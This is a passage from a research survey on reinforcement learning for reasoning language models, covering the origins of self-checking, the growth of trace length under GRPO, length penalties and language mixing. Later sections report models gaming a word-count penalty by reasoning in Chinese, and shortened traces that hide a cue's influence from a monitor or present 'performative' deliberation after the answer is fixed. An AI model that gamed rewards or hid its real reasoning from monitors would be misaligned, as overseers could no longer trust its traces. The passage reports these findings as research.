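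The four types are convincing, but the count is a poor measure of whether reflection helps. Suppose a model retries mostly on hard problems, and each retry raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%. Retrying triples the model's success rate on these problems, yet 70% of the retries still appear in wrong responses. A fair test would compare continuations from the same point with and without the retry.

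The same objection applies to *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), which studied models that take images as well as text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already produced "aha"-like expressions, and their frequency rose from 6.07 to 11.98 in one version trained with GRPO. Responses containing them were no more accurate after training (18.68, against 20.17 before). If training spread the expressions to harder problems, the accuracy of these responses could fall even if reflection helped.

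None of this work tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt. Without a prompt template, it was the least likely of the models they tested to answer a question at all, which made it a good candidate for an untouched base model. It still produced a fair number of self-reflections. One response contained "Aha! I can use this", and another broke off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

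*From Emergence to Control* (2025) similarly concludes, from the network's internal activations, that the ability to self-reflect develops during pretraining. Even in models that rarely reflect in writing, these activations differ between contexts that involve self-reflection and those that don't.

The V3-Base result undermines the strongest interpretation of the "aha moment", that reward created a behaviour the model had never shown. Reward may still have made a rare behaviour common over a long training run.

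### One reward, ten base models

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math families with the same reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each run used GRPO and about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems. They used no format reward, because penalising badly formatted answers discouraged exploration in weaker models.

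They argue that keywords are only weakly related to real checking, so they had GPT-4o label four behaviours in the responses instead: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and enumeration (trying cases one by one). Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models, including all six below.

| Base model | Behaviour during training | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% | 27.6% → 49.6% |
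| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration rose 3–4 fold from a low level | 11.3% → 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration rose 3–4 fold from a low level | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Checking common from the start, little change | 40.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Checking common from the start, little change | 45.9% → 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Checking rare throughout | 5.3% → 18.6% |

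The two larger Qwen models wrote longer responses and became about 15 points more accurate, but they checked their work about as often as before. Longer traces are therefore not evidence of more checking. In Mistral-7B-v0.1, part of the extra length was incoherent text in mixed languages.

The table partly supports each view. Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence for the reward view outside DeepSeek's own work, since the share of its responses that included checking rose from almost none to half when only correctness was rewarded. It also improved on problems that the base model couldn't solve in many attempts. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model, whereas the base models that Yue and colleagues studied caught up with their trained versions. But Mistral-7B-v0.1 never started checking under the same kind of reward, and the larger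 Qwen models already did so before reinforcement learning began, as the pretraining view predicts.

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues also supports the developer view. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before running the same reinforcement learning. Accuracy started higher than in the run from the base model but levelled off lower. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, the rates of verification, backtracking and enumeration all peaked lower than in the base model's run. With 500 steps, verification and enumeration declined late in the reinforcement learning. Neat solutions usually omit the author's false starts, so a model that imitates such solutions produces fewer checks for the reward to reinforce.

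### Tracing "wait" to the training data

The most detailed evidence on where self-checking comes from concerns the word "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 120 models and checkpoints write it when solving mathematics problems. These included 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy in those runs rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of them "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B improved from 10.8% to 91.4% on a 500-problem MATH test and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

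OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, which show when the model began using the word "wait". The 7-billion-parameter version wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, whose data included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has a similar effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from base models that lacked the word, 13 began using it.

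The one exception among the 18 runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base. The word appeared once in 434,190 tokens before training and 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards, mostly in self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was latent in the base model.

When the base model already uses the word, whether reinforcement learning makes it more frequent depends on the training recipe. OLMo-3's released reinforcement-learning run raised the word's frequency from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens. A 400-step run from the same base model, with a different GRPO recipe and no KL penalty, lowered it slightly.

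In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", then trained it with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The word, which had become a verbal tic in those traces, fell from 7.52 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to none, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. It also nearly disappeared when they raised the length limit so that fewer long responses would fail for being cut off.

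Word counts are an imperfect measure of self-checking, though. The version of Mistral-Small-24B that Zeng and colleagues trained appears in both studies. It almost never wrote "wait" in Kou and colleagues' test, although GPT-4o had found verification and backtracking in about half of its responses. This may be partly because it checks its work in other words. In one printed response, it substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the correct answer.

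The other possibility is that GPT-4o counted too much text as self-checking. Kou and colleagues compared two automated judges with the consensus of human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. According to the experts, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One judge's results were fairly close to the experts', but the other's showed the share falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. Zeng and colleagues used a different judge on different problems, so this doesn't overturn their result, but their figure of 50% is weak evidence until humans check it.

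Kou and colleagues also tested what "wait" signals. They gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| | After an inserted error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

A standard measure from signal detection, $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, scores how well the word "wait" separates cases with a real error from cases without one. Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. During reinforcement learning, $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The model wrote "wait" more often in both cases, but the increase was much larger after real errors. In this run, at least, the model learned to write "wait" in midtraining, and reward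 made the word a more reliable sign of an error. The test covers only inserted arithmetic errors and doesn't record whether the model went on to correct them.

### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

A model can detect an error in its trace and still give an answer that it would have given anyway. Yu and colleagues turned their truncation test, described earlier, into a score called the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a question $q$, a trace of $T$ tokens and the model's eventual answer $y$, let $p_k$ be the probability of $y$ when the model has to answer after only the first $k$ tokens. Then

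$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It is zero when $p_k$ and $p_T$ are equal.

Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.1 throughout the first half of a trace and 0.9 throughout the second. With natural logarithms, each token in the first half contributes about 0.37 and each token in the second contributes nothing, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, CIR is zero, even if the reasoning looks careful.

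The Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a trace makes sense without the question. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, for the answer twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing, so an average SR near zero means the traces are very vague.

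After outcome-based training, 18 of the 40 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Geometry traces tended to gain concrete steps, such as the equations of two lines and their intersection. On a task requiring a series of operations on a matrix, accuracy improved while the trace shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. Tasks with higher initial scores tended to have higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This somewhat supports the pretraining view, although the starting models had already been through instruction tuning.

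The researchers found two remedies. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they fine-tuned the model on explanations by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. They left the answers out of the training data.

| Explanations used | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2–8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
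| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

A few dozen examples were enough to change what outcome reward then reinforced. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no explanations to roughly 50–63% with the larger sets.

The second remedy adds either score to the reward, as in $r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$, and needs no expert traces. Raising one score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, but scores still improved under a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, which resolves most of this concern. The added reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers.

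CIR is a poor measure of checking in particular, because it counts checks that confirm the answer as wasted text. Suppose the model in the 1,000-token example adds another 1,000 tokens of checks that leave the answer's probability at 0.9. CIR falls by half, to about 0.09. But if such checks catch an error in one attempt out of 20, they can raise accuracy by up to five percentage points, even though they change nothing in the other 19. A low CIR shows that a particular answer didn't depend on most of its trace, but not that the habit of checking is useless.

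### Answers fixed early in the trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked a similar question of much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict each model's final multiple-choice answer from successive portions of its trace, using three methods. The first was an attention probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. The second, forced answering, cut the trace off and made the model choose an answer. The third used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text and reported whether the model had committed to an answer.

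On MMLU-Redux, whose questions depend mainly on recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. Boppana and colleagues call the text between these two points "performative", meaning that it reads as deliberation although the answer is already fixed. In one trace about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to the eventual answer before the first step. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

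On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the gap between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy along the trace. A gap near zero means the visible reasoning kept pace with the internal answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even hard questions produced some performative text. Smaller models distilled from R1 were less performative on MMLU-Redux, probably because they had to work out more of the answers.

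In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence started above 90% and never dropped below it. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking made up about 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. The paper's abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, which overstates a roughly twofold difference. Many of the reconsiderations in the confident traces probably did not reflect real uncertainty.

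The timing of written reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's prediction was also inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift, so they don't settle whether the written reconsideration causes the change of answer or only reflects a change that has already happened.

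Some checks clearly coincide with a real correction. In a question about printing an element of a tuple in Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the model reasoned with Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model began to consider how Python 3 differs, and both the written answer and the probe's prediction changed. Mistral-Small-24B's failed substitution is another case. Liu and colleagues found corrections even in a base model.

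It is less clear how common such corrections are. Kou and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that reflections written after a first answer mostly confirm it, and Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that suppressing words like "wait" only slightly reduces the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. Boppana and colleagues found similar evidence for easy questions by stopping traces early. When they ended each MMLU-Redux trace once the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The discarded text was mostly unnecessary, but some of the lost accuracy may have come from cutting off late corrections.

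Given DeepSeek-R1's mixed training, outcome reward alone may not explain its performative passages, though it gave the model no reason to drop them.

### An experiment to separate the views

The evidence so far makes it unlikely that reward created self-checking in the models studied. It doesn't settle how much the base model's starting rate of checking matters in the end, or how many of the checks are useful. Answering both questions would require tracking self-checking itself from the training data through a long training run, as Kou and colleagues did for one word.

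OLMo-3 would be a suitable model for testing this. Researchers could repeat its midtraining several times, keeping all, a tenth, a hundredth or none of the passages in which a writer checks and revises a result. They would then train each copy with the same outcome reward. If reward determines how often a model checks its work, the copies should converge on similar rates, though the heavily filtered ones would take longer. The differences should persist if the rate depends on the base model instead. If the copy trained without any such passages still checked its work, that would be the best evidence yet for DeepSeek's original claim, though some examples from ordinary pretraining would surely get past the filter.

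At each checkpoint, the researchers would also need to measure what a check does. From the same partial trace $h$, they could start some continuations with a check, such as substituting the result, and others with a neutral next step, and compare how often each group ends correctly:

$$\Delta(h) = P(\text{correct}\mid h,\ \text{check}) - P(\text{correct}\mid h,\ \text{no check})$$

Averaging this comparison over many partial traces estimates how much checking contributes to the reward, and so how strongly training should favour it. Running the comparison separately on traces with and without an error would show whether the gains come from corrections, and how often checking replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, as in the response that changed 12 to 4.

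Human readers would have to validate the labels, since one automated judge did so badly. The runs would also have to be long, because slow convergence could look like a permanent difference after only a few hundred steps.

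## Why traces grow longer

When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model the same 500 MATH problems, R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long. Correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, and wrong ones averaged 8,206, compared with 1,039. Many researchers took such growth as a sign that outcome reward teaches a model to reason at length because hard problems require it. Liu and colleagues argued that some of it could come from the training formula, which divides by response length and so penalises each token less in a long wrong response than in a short one.

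### Where extra length helps

As explained earlier, a model has to write out the steps when a problem requires a long enough sequence of dependent ones. If a problem takes 3,000 tokens of working, only rollouts of about that length earn the reward, and training makes them more common. By the same logic, traces should shrink where the working doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model's responses to questions about audio shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO.

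DeepSeek's later models provide large-scale evidence that longer traces can improve accuracy. The company trained its main model with a length penalty and an experimental version, Speciale, with a weaker one (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

| Benchmark | V3.2 | Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1%, 16,000 tokens | 96.0%, 23,000 tokens |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5%, 19,000 tokens | 99.2%, 27,000 tokens |
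| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3%, 27,000 tokens | 84.5%, 45,000 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4%, 7,000 tokens | 85.7%, 16,000 tokens |

On HMMT, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote about 40% more text than DeepSeek-V3.2 and had an error rate of 0.8%, down from 7.5%. The weaker length penalty probably isn't the only cause of the improvement, since DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added data and rewards for mathematical proofs.

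In smaller models, accuracy stops improving with length sooner. For *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually rose with average length, reached a peak, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. In one of the models, the pattern persisted when they doubled the length limit at evaluation, so truncation doesn't explain it there.

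Nohara and colleagues found a better explanation by sampling many responses to each problem. As traces lengthened, responses to the same problem varied more, but the most common answer was correct on more problems, even where the average response was getting worse. Longer traces can therefore help someone who takes the most common answer from 64 responses while hurting someone who samples only one. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics benchmarks, two of the models kept improving over the whole range of lengths, one from 13.3% to 21.5%.

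*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reports a similar peak within single problems. When DeepSeek-R1 attempted each AIME 2024 problem 50 times, its accuracy on many problems rose with trace length and then fell. In multiplication, the peak appeared for numbers of seven to twelve digits. Trace length made no difference for smaller numbers, which R1 always multiplied correctly, or for larger ones, which it almost always got wrong.

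They suggest that very long traces may fail because the model persists with a bad approach, or because it finds the right answer and then wrongly rejects it. If the approach was bad from the start, it caused both the failure and the extra length, so comparisons of this kind exaggerate the harm done by extra tokens. This objection applies less to Nohara and colleagues' result because they compared whole training runs.

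### The division by length

As mentioned earlier, the original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its length in tokens, $T_i$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

Each token now has a weight of $A_i/T_i$, the answer's advantage divided by its length in tokens, instead of $A_i$. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.5, each token's weight is −0.005 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 1,000. In a correct answer with an advantage of +0.5, the weights are +0.005 and +0.0005. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and encourages short correct answers more per token than long ones.

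The inner sum is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole rollout, so the longer rollout's tenfold token count doesn't cancel the division by length. Without the division, training would lower the log-probability of both failures with the same weight, 0.5. With it, the longer failure has a tenth of the shorter one's weight. In effect, each rollout's reward is $A_i/T_i$, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a higher reward than a wrong answer of 100.

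The consequence is clearest for a trace in progress. Suppose the model's chance of success is $s$ whether it finishes now or keeps writing, and its average success rate on the question is $p$. Finishing at length $T$ is then worth, on average,

$$\frac{s-p}{T}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$, the formula gives −0.0004 at 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 at 4,000, so training favours the longer version even though the extra 3,000 tokens achieve nothing. If $s$ is 0.9, the signs reverse and training favours stopping early. The formula therefore predicts longer failures and shorter successes, so the average length may not rise.

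Researchers disagree about how much this length bias matters. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions make responses longer because they produce more wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias does more damage in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of the whole response. The second argument is stronger for average length, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If 14 of 16 answers are wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of only −0.125 and each right answer has +0.875. Even with this balance, wrong answers can still get longer while right answers get shorter.

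A small measurement in *R²PO* (2026) partly fits that prediction. After 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers to 100 school mathematics problems still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. Nohara and colleagues saw a much bigger gap in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose attempts at the same question varied widely in length. The standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean, compared with 0.45 in a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output to write long traces. Dividing by length made training unstable in Qwen3-1.7B-Base but not in the other model. Differences between starting models may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

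Liu and colleagues tested their explanation with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew longer as reward rose under both, but once reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar.

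"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" also reports results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO. Its average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.4%, and its score on AIME 2024 reached 43.3%, with responses limited to 3,000 tokens. SimpleRL-Zero-7B, a comparable model whose training code divides the loss by response length, averaged 46.6%, though the two runs differed in other ways. The paper's comparison on a smaller model is better evidence, but it changed two terms in the training objective at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

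The problem also affects PPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five public PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar bias for PPO when a common setting makes the final reward count less for earlier tokens. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, published nine months after Liu and colleagues' paper, drops the standard deviation but still divides by length.

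Other technical details can shorten traces instead. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that a KL penalty applied to every token penalizes long responses more, and describes adding a reward for length to compensate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a bias that arises when hardware failures interrupt rollouts. If the system restarts them from scratch, short rollouts are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write less. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token and resuming where the rollout stopped.

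### Penalties, budgets and short examples

Developers who want shorter traces usually change the reward. The main designs differ in which responses they penalise:

- **A hard limit.** ThinkPrune cuts each rollout off at a fixed number of tokens and then checks the answer. A response that fits within the limit gains nothing from being shorter.
- **A target in the prompt.** L1 tells the model how many tokens to use and subtracts a penalty for missing the target in either direction.
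- **A comparison within the group.** Among correct answers, the shortest response in the group earns a bonus and the longest pays a penalty of the same size. Wrong answers never earn the bonus.
- **A charge that depends on difficulty.** The Adaptive Length Penalty, which Nohara and colleagues used, multiplies the charge per token by the model's success rate on the question, so that hard questions leave more room.

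A developer can also set a target for the average trace length. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the strength of its length penalty during training to meet a token budget, and it kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model close to budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

Moderate pressure to shorten traces often does not reduce accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, which scored 52.4% on a hard mathematics benchmark with 13,213 tokens per response. Ordinary GRPO raised the score to 57.1% with 11,079 tokens, and a version of GRPO that rescales rewards by length reached 60.1% with 7,923.

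Tighter token budgets reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), accuracy on a MATH test was 86.6% under the tightest budget, 87.6% under a budget of 5,120 tokens and 88.8% under 6,144.

*APR* (2026) also objects that a single penalty on the whole trace doesn't distinguish repeated checks from necessary steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several designs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some of the designs score individual steps as well as the final answer. The averages below cover six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

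| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 42.3% | 9,988 | 26.7% |
| Outcome reward, penalty on the whole trace | 42.6% | 5,146 | 29.8% |
| Outcome and step rewards, no penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 | 32.5% |
| Same, with a fixed penalty per step | 42.7% | 2,930 | 25.2% |
| Same, with an adaptive penalty per step | 46.5% | 4,367 | 34.0% |

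The fixed penalty produced the shortest traces, but compared with no penalty, it lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and by 2.0 points on the easier MATH-500. It had evidently removed steps needed to solve the harder problems. The adaptive version cut a third of the tokens without this loss, although most of its accuracy gain over the whole-trace penalty came from the step rewards.

Models can also exploit length penalties, as they can any reward. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised word counts, their models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a counter that relies on spaces would presumably have missed most of them.

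Another approach is to fine-tune a model on short or compressed traces, which it learns to imitate without being scored on length. Zeng and colleagues' experiment with short, tidy solutions, described earlier, suggests that this may reduce both self-checking and final accuracy. However, those solutions weren't compressed versions of the model's own traces, and such versions might preserve more of the checks.

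### What shortening removes

A shorter trace may give the same answer but be less informative to a reader. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with either the hard limit, the group comparison or the prompt target. They tried the prompt target at three lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and method.

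They measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps other models predict what the first model will do on a similar question. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the accuracy of the predictions without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ the accuracy with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the trace raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors, and NSG is 0.3.

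NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent rather than because steps were missing. The models gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, and no explanation could have predicted this variation. Across the 15 combinations, the change in NSG correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at only 0.46 with the change in length. The group comparison shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and slightly raised NSG.

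Olmo3-7B was asked to predict diabetes from patient records. Before training, it answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its traces still described glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

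Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability by adding a cue that could sway the model's answer and asking a monitor to detect the cue's influence from the trace. When the cue was a user's political or personal preference, the monitor detected its influence about as well even after traces were shortened by 70%. When the cue was a sentence in a medical question suggesting a wrong answer, its influence became harder to detect under the heaviest compression. For Qwen3-4B with a 512-token target, the monitor's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

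The shortened traces hid the cue's influence in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the cue, the share whose traces appeared to ignore it rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, when the cue was the reason for the answer. How much training had shortened a trace relative to the original model predicted this loss of information better than the trace's final length did, so a trace can leave out the cue's role even when it has plenty of room to state it.

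These results come from models trained on mathematics and tested on short decisions. In long programming tasks, stating a plan may take many more tokens than stating a cue, and compression could remove more of the information needed for monitoring.

### How much each cause explains

The division by length can't account for most of R1-Zero's growth, because it favours brevity in correct answers, and those grew about as much as the wrong ones. Some of the growth in correct answers comes from harder problems that R1-Zero could solve and its base model couldn't. The division better explains why wrong answers kept getting longer after accuracy had stopped improving in Liu and colleagues' GRPO run. Nobody has repeated R1-Zero's training without the division, so the exact share of the growth it caused is unknown.

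Much of the remaining text is unnecessary on easy problems. R1's traces on school mathematics averaged 1,388 tokens, and Marjanović and colleagues cut them by nearly half with little loss of accuracy. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO lengthened responses on the easiest benchmark from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. The length-aware version of GRPO scored 94.0% with 1,764 tokens.

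The unneeded share of a trace is harder to estimate for difficult problems. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimated accuracy at successive points in the traces of six models and found that 41.1% to 74.4% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked. These figures probably overstate the waste, since a model can't predict where the peak will be, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

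In current models, the developer's settings may matter more than either explanation. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes. The company trained separate specialists for them, with different length penalties and context limits, then merged the specialists into one model. On the February 2026 HMMT competition, the larger version, V4-Pro, scored 31.7% without a reasoning trace, 94.0% in its ordinary reasoning mode and 95.2% in its longest. On Apex, a harder set of mathematics problems, the scores were 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3%. The longest mode gained only 1.2 points over the ordinary one on HMMT but 10.9 on Apex, so the extra reasoning can be mostly filler on some problems and necessary on others.

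## Why traces mix languages and become hard to read

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between Chinese and English within a single trace. DeepSeek suggests in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this might be because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. The training data explains which languages appeared. A bilingual model can still keep to the language of the question, but outcome reward gave R1-Zero no incentive to do so.

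For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational example traces, then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

An English trace of 400 words, 20 of them Chinese, would score 0.95. DeepSeek added this figure directly to the rest of the reward.

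The language-consistency reward can have more influence than its size suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, and eight of the traces are entirely in English while the other eight are 90% English. The language scores average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the all-English traces get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones get −1. Correct and incorrect answers get these same advantages, +1 and −1, when half the group is correct. Language consistency can thus determine the whole update on questions the model always answers correctly, since correctness gives no signal there.

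DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Without the reward, language consistency fell gradually but modestly over about 5,000 steps, with the plotted scores staying above roughly 0.86. The reward view predicts this kind of decline when training does not reward consistency. With the reward, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower.

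### Which models mix languages

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from different stages of training on Chinese and English versions of 500 MATH problems. They counted the responses that switched language at least once, ignoring formulas and variable names, which look the same in both languages.

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Mixed, Chinese prompts | Mixed, English prompts |
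|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0.0% |
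| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.0% |

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen's developers, switched languages an average of 7.22 times per Chinese problem. It almost never switched on English problems, so its mixing was mostly a move toward English.

Some of the switches look practical. In one Chinese trace, the model used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The word takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two, and one of the equivalents can also mean "meaningless" in everyday use. Other traces used English theorem names or stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes the model got stuck and continued entirely in English, often without solving the problem.

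Li and colleagues attribute the mixing to outcome-based reinforcement learning, but they call this preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. In the DeepSeek rows, R1-Zero mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, even though DeepSeek had added the language reward to R1 to stop the mixing. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because their sampling method always picked the most probable token. The ranking also depends on the measure. R1 switched languages more often, but only 0.38% of its text was in the other language, compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek's reward measured the share of words.

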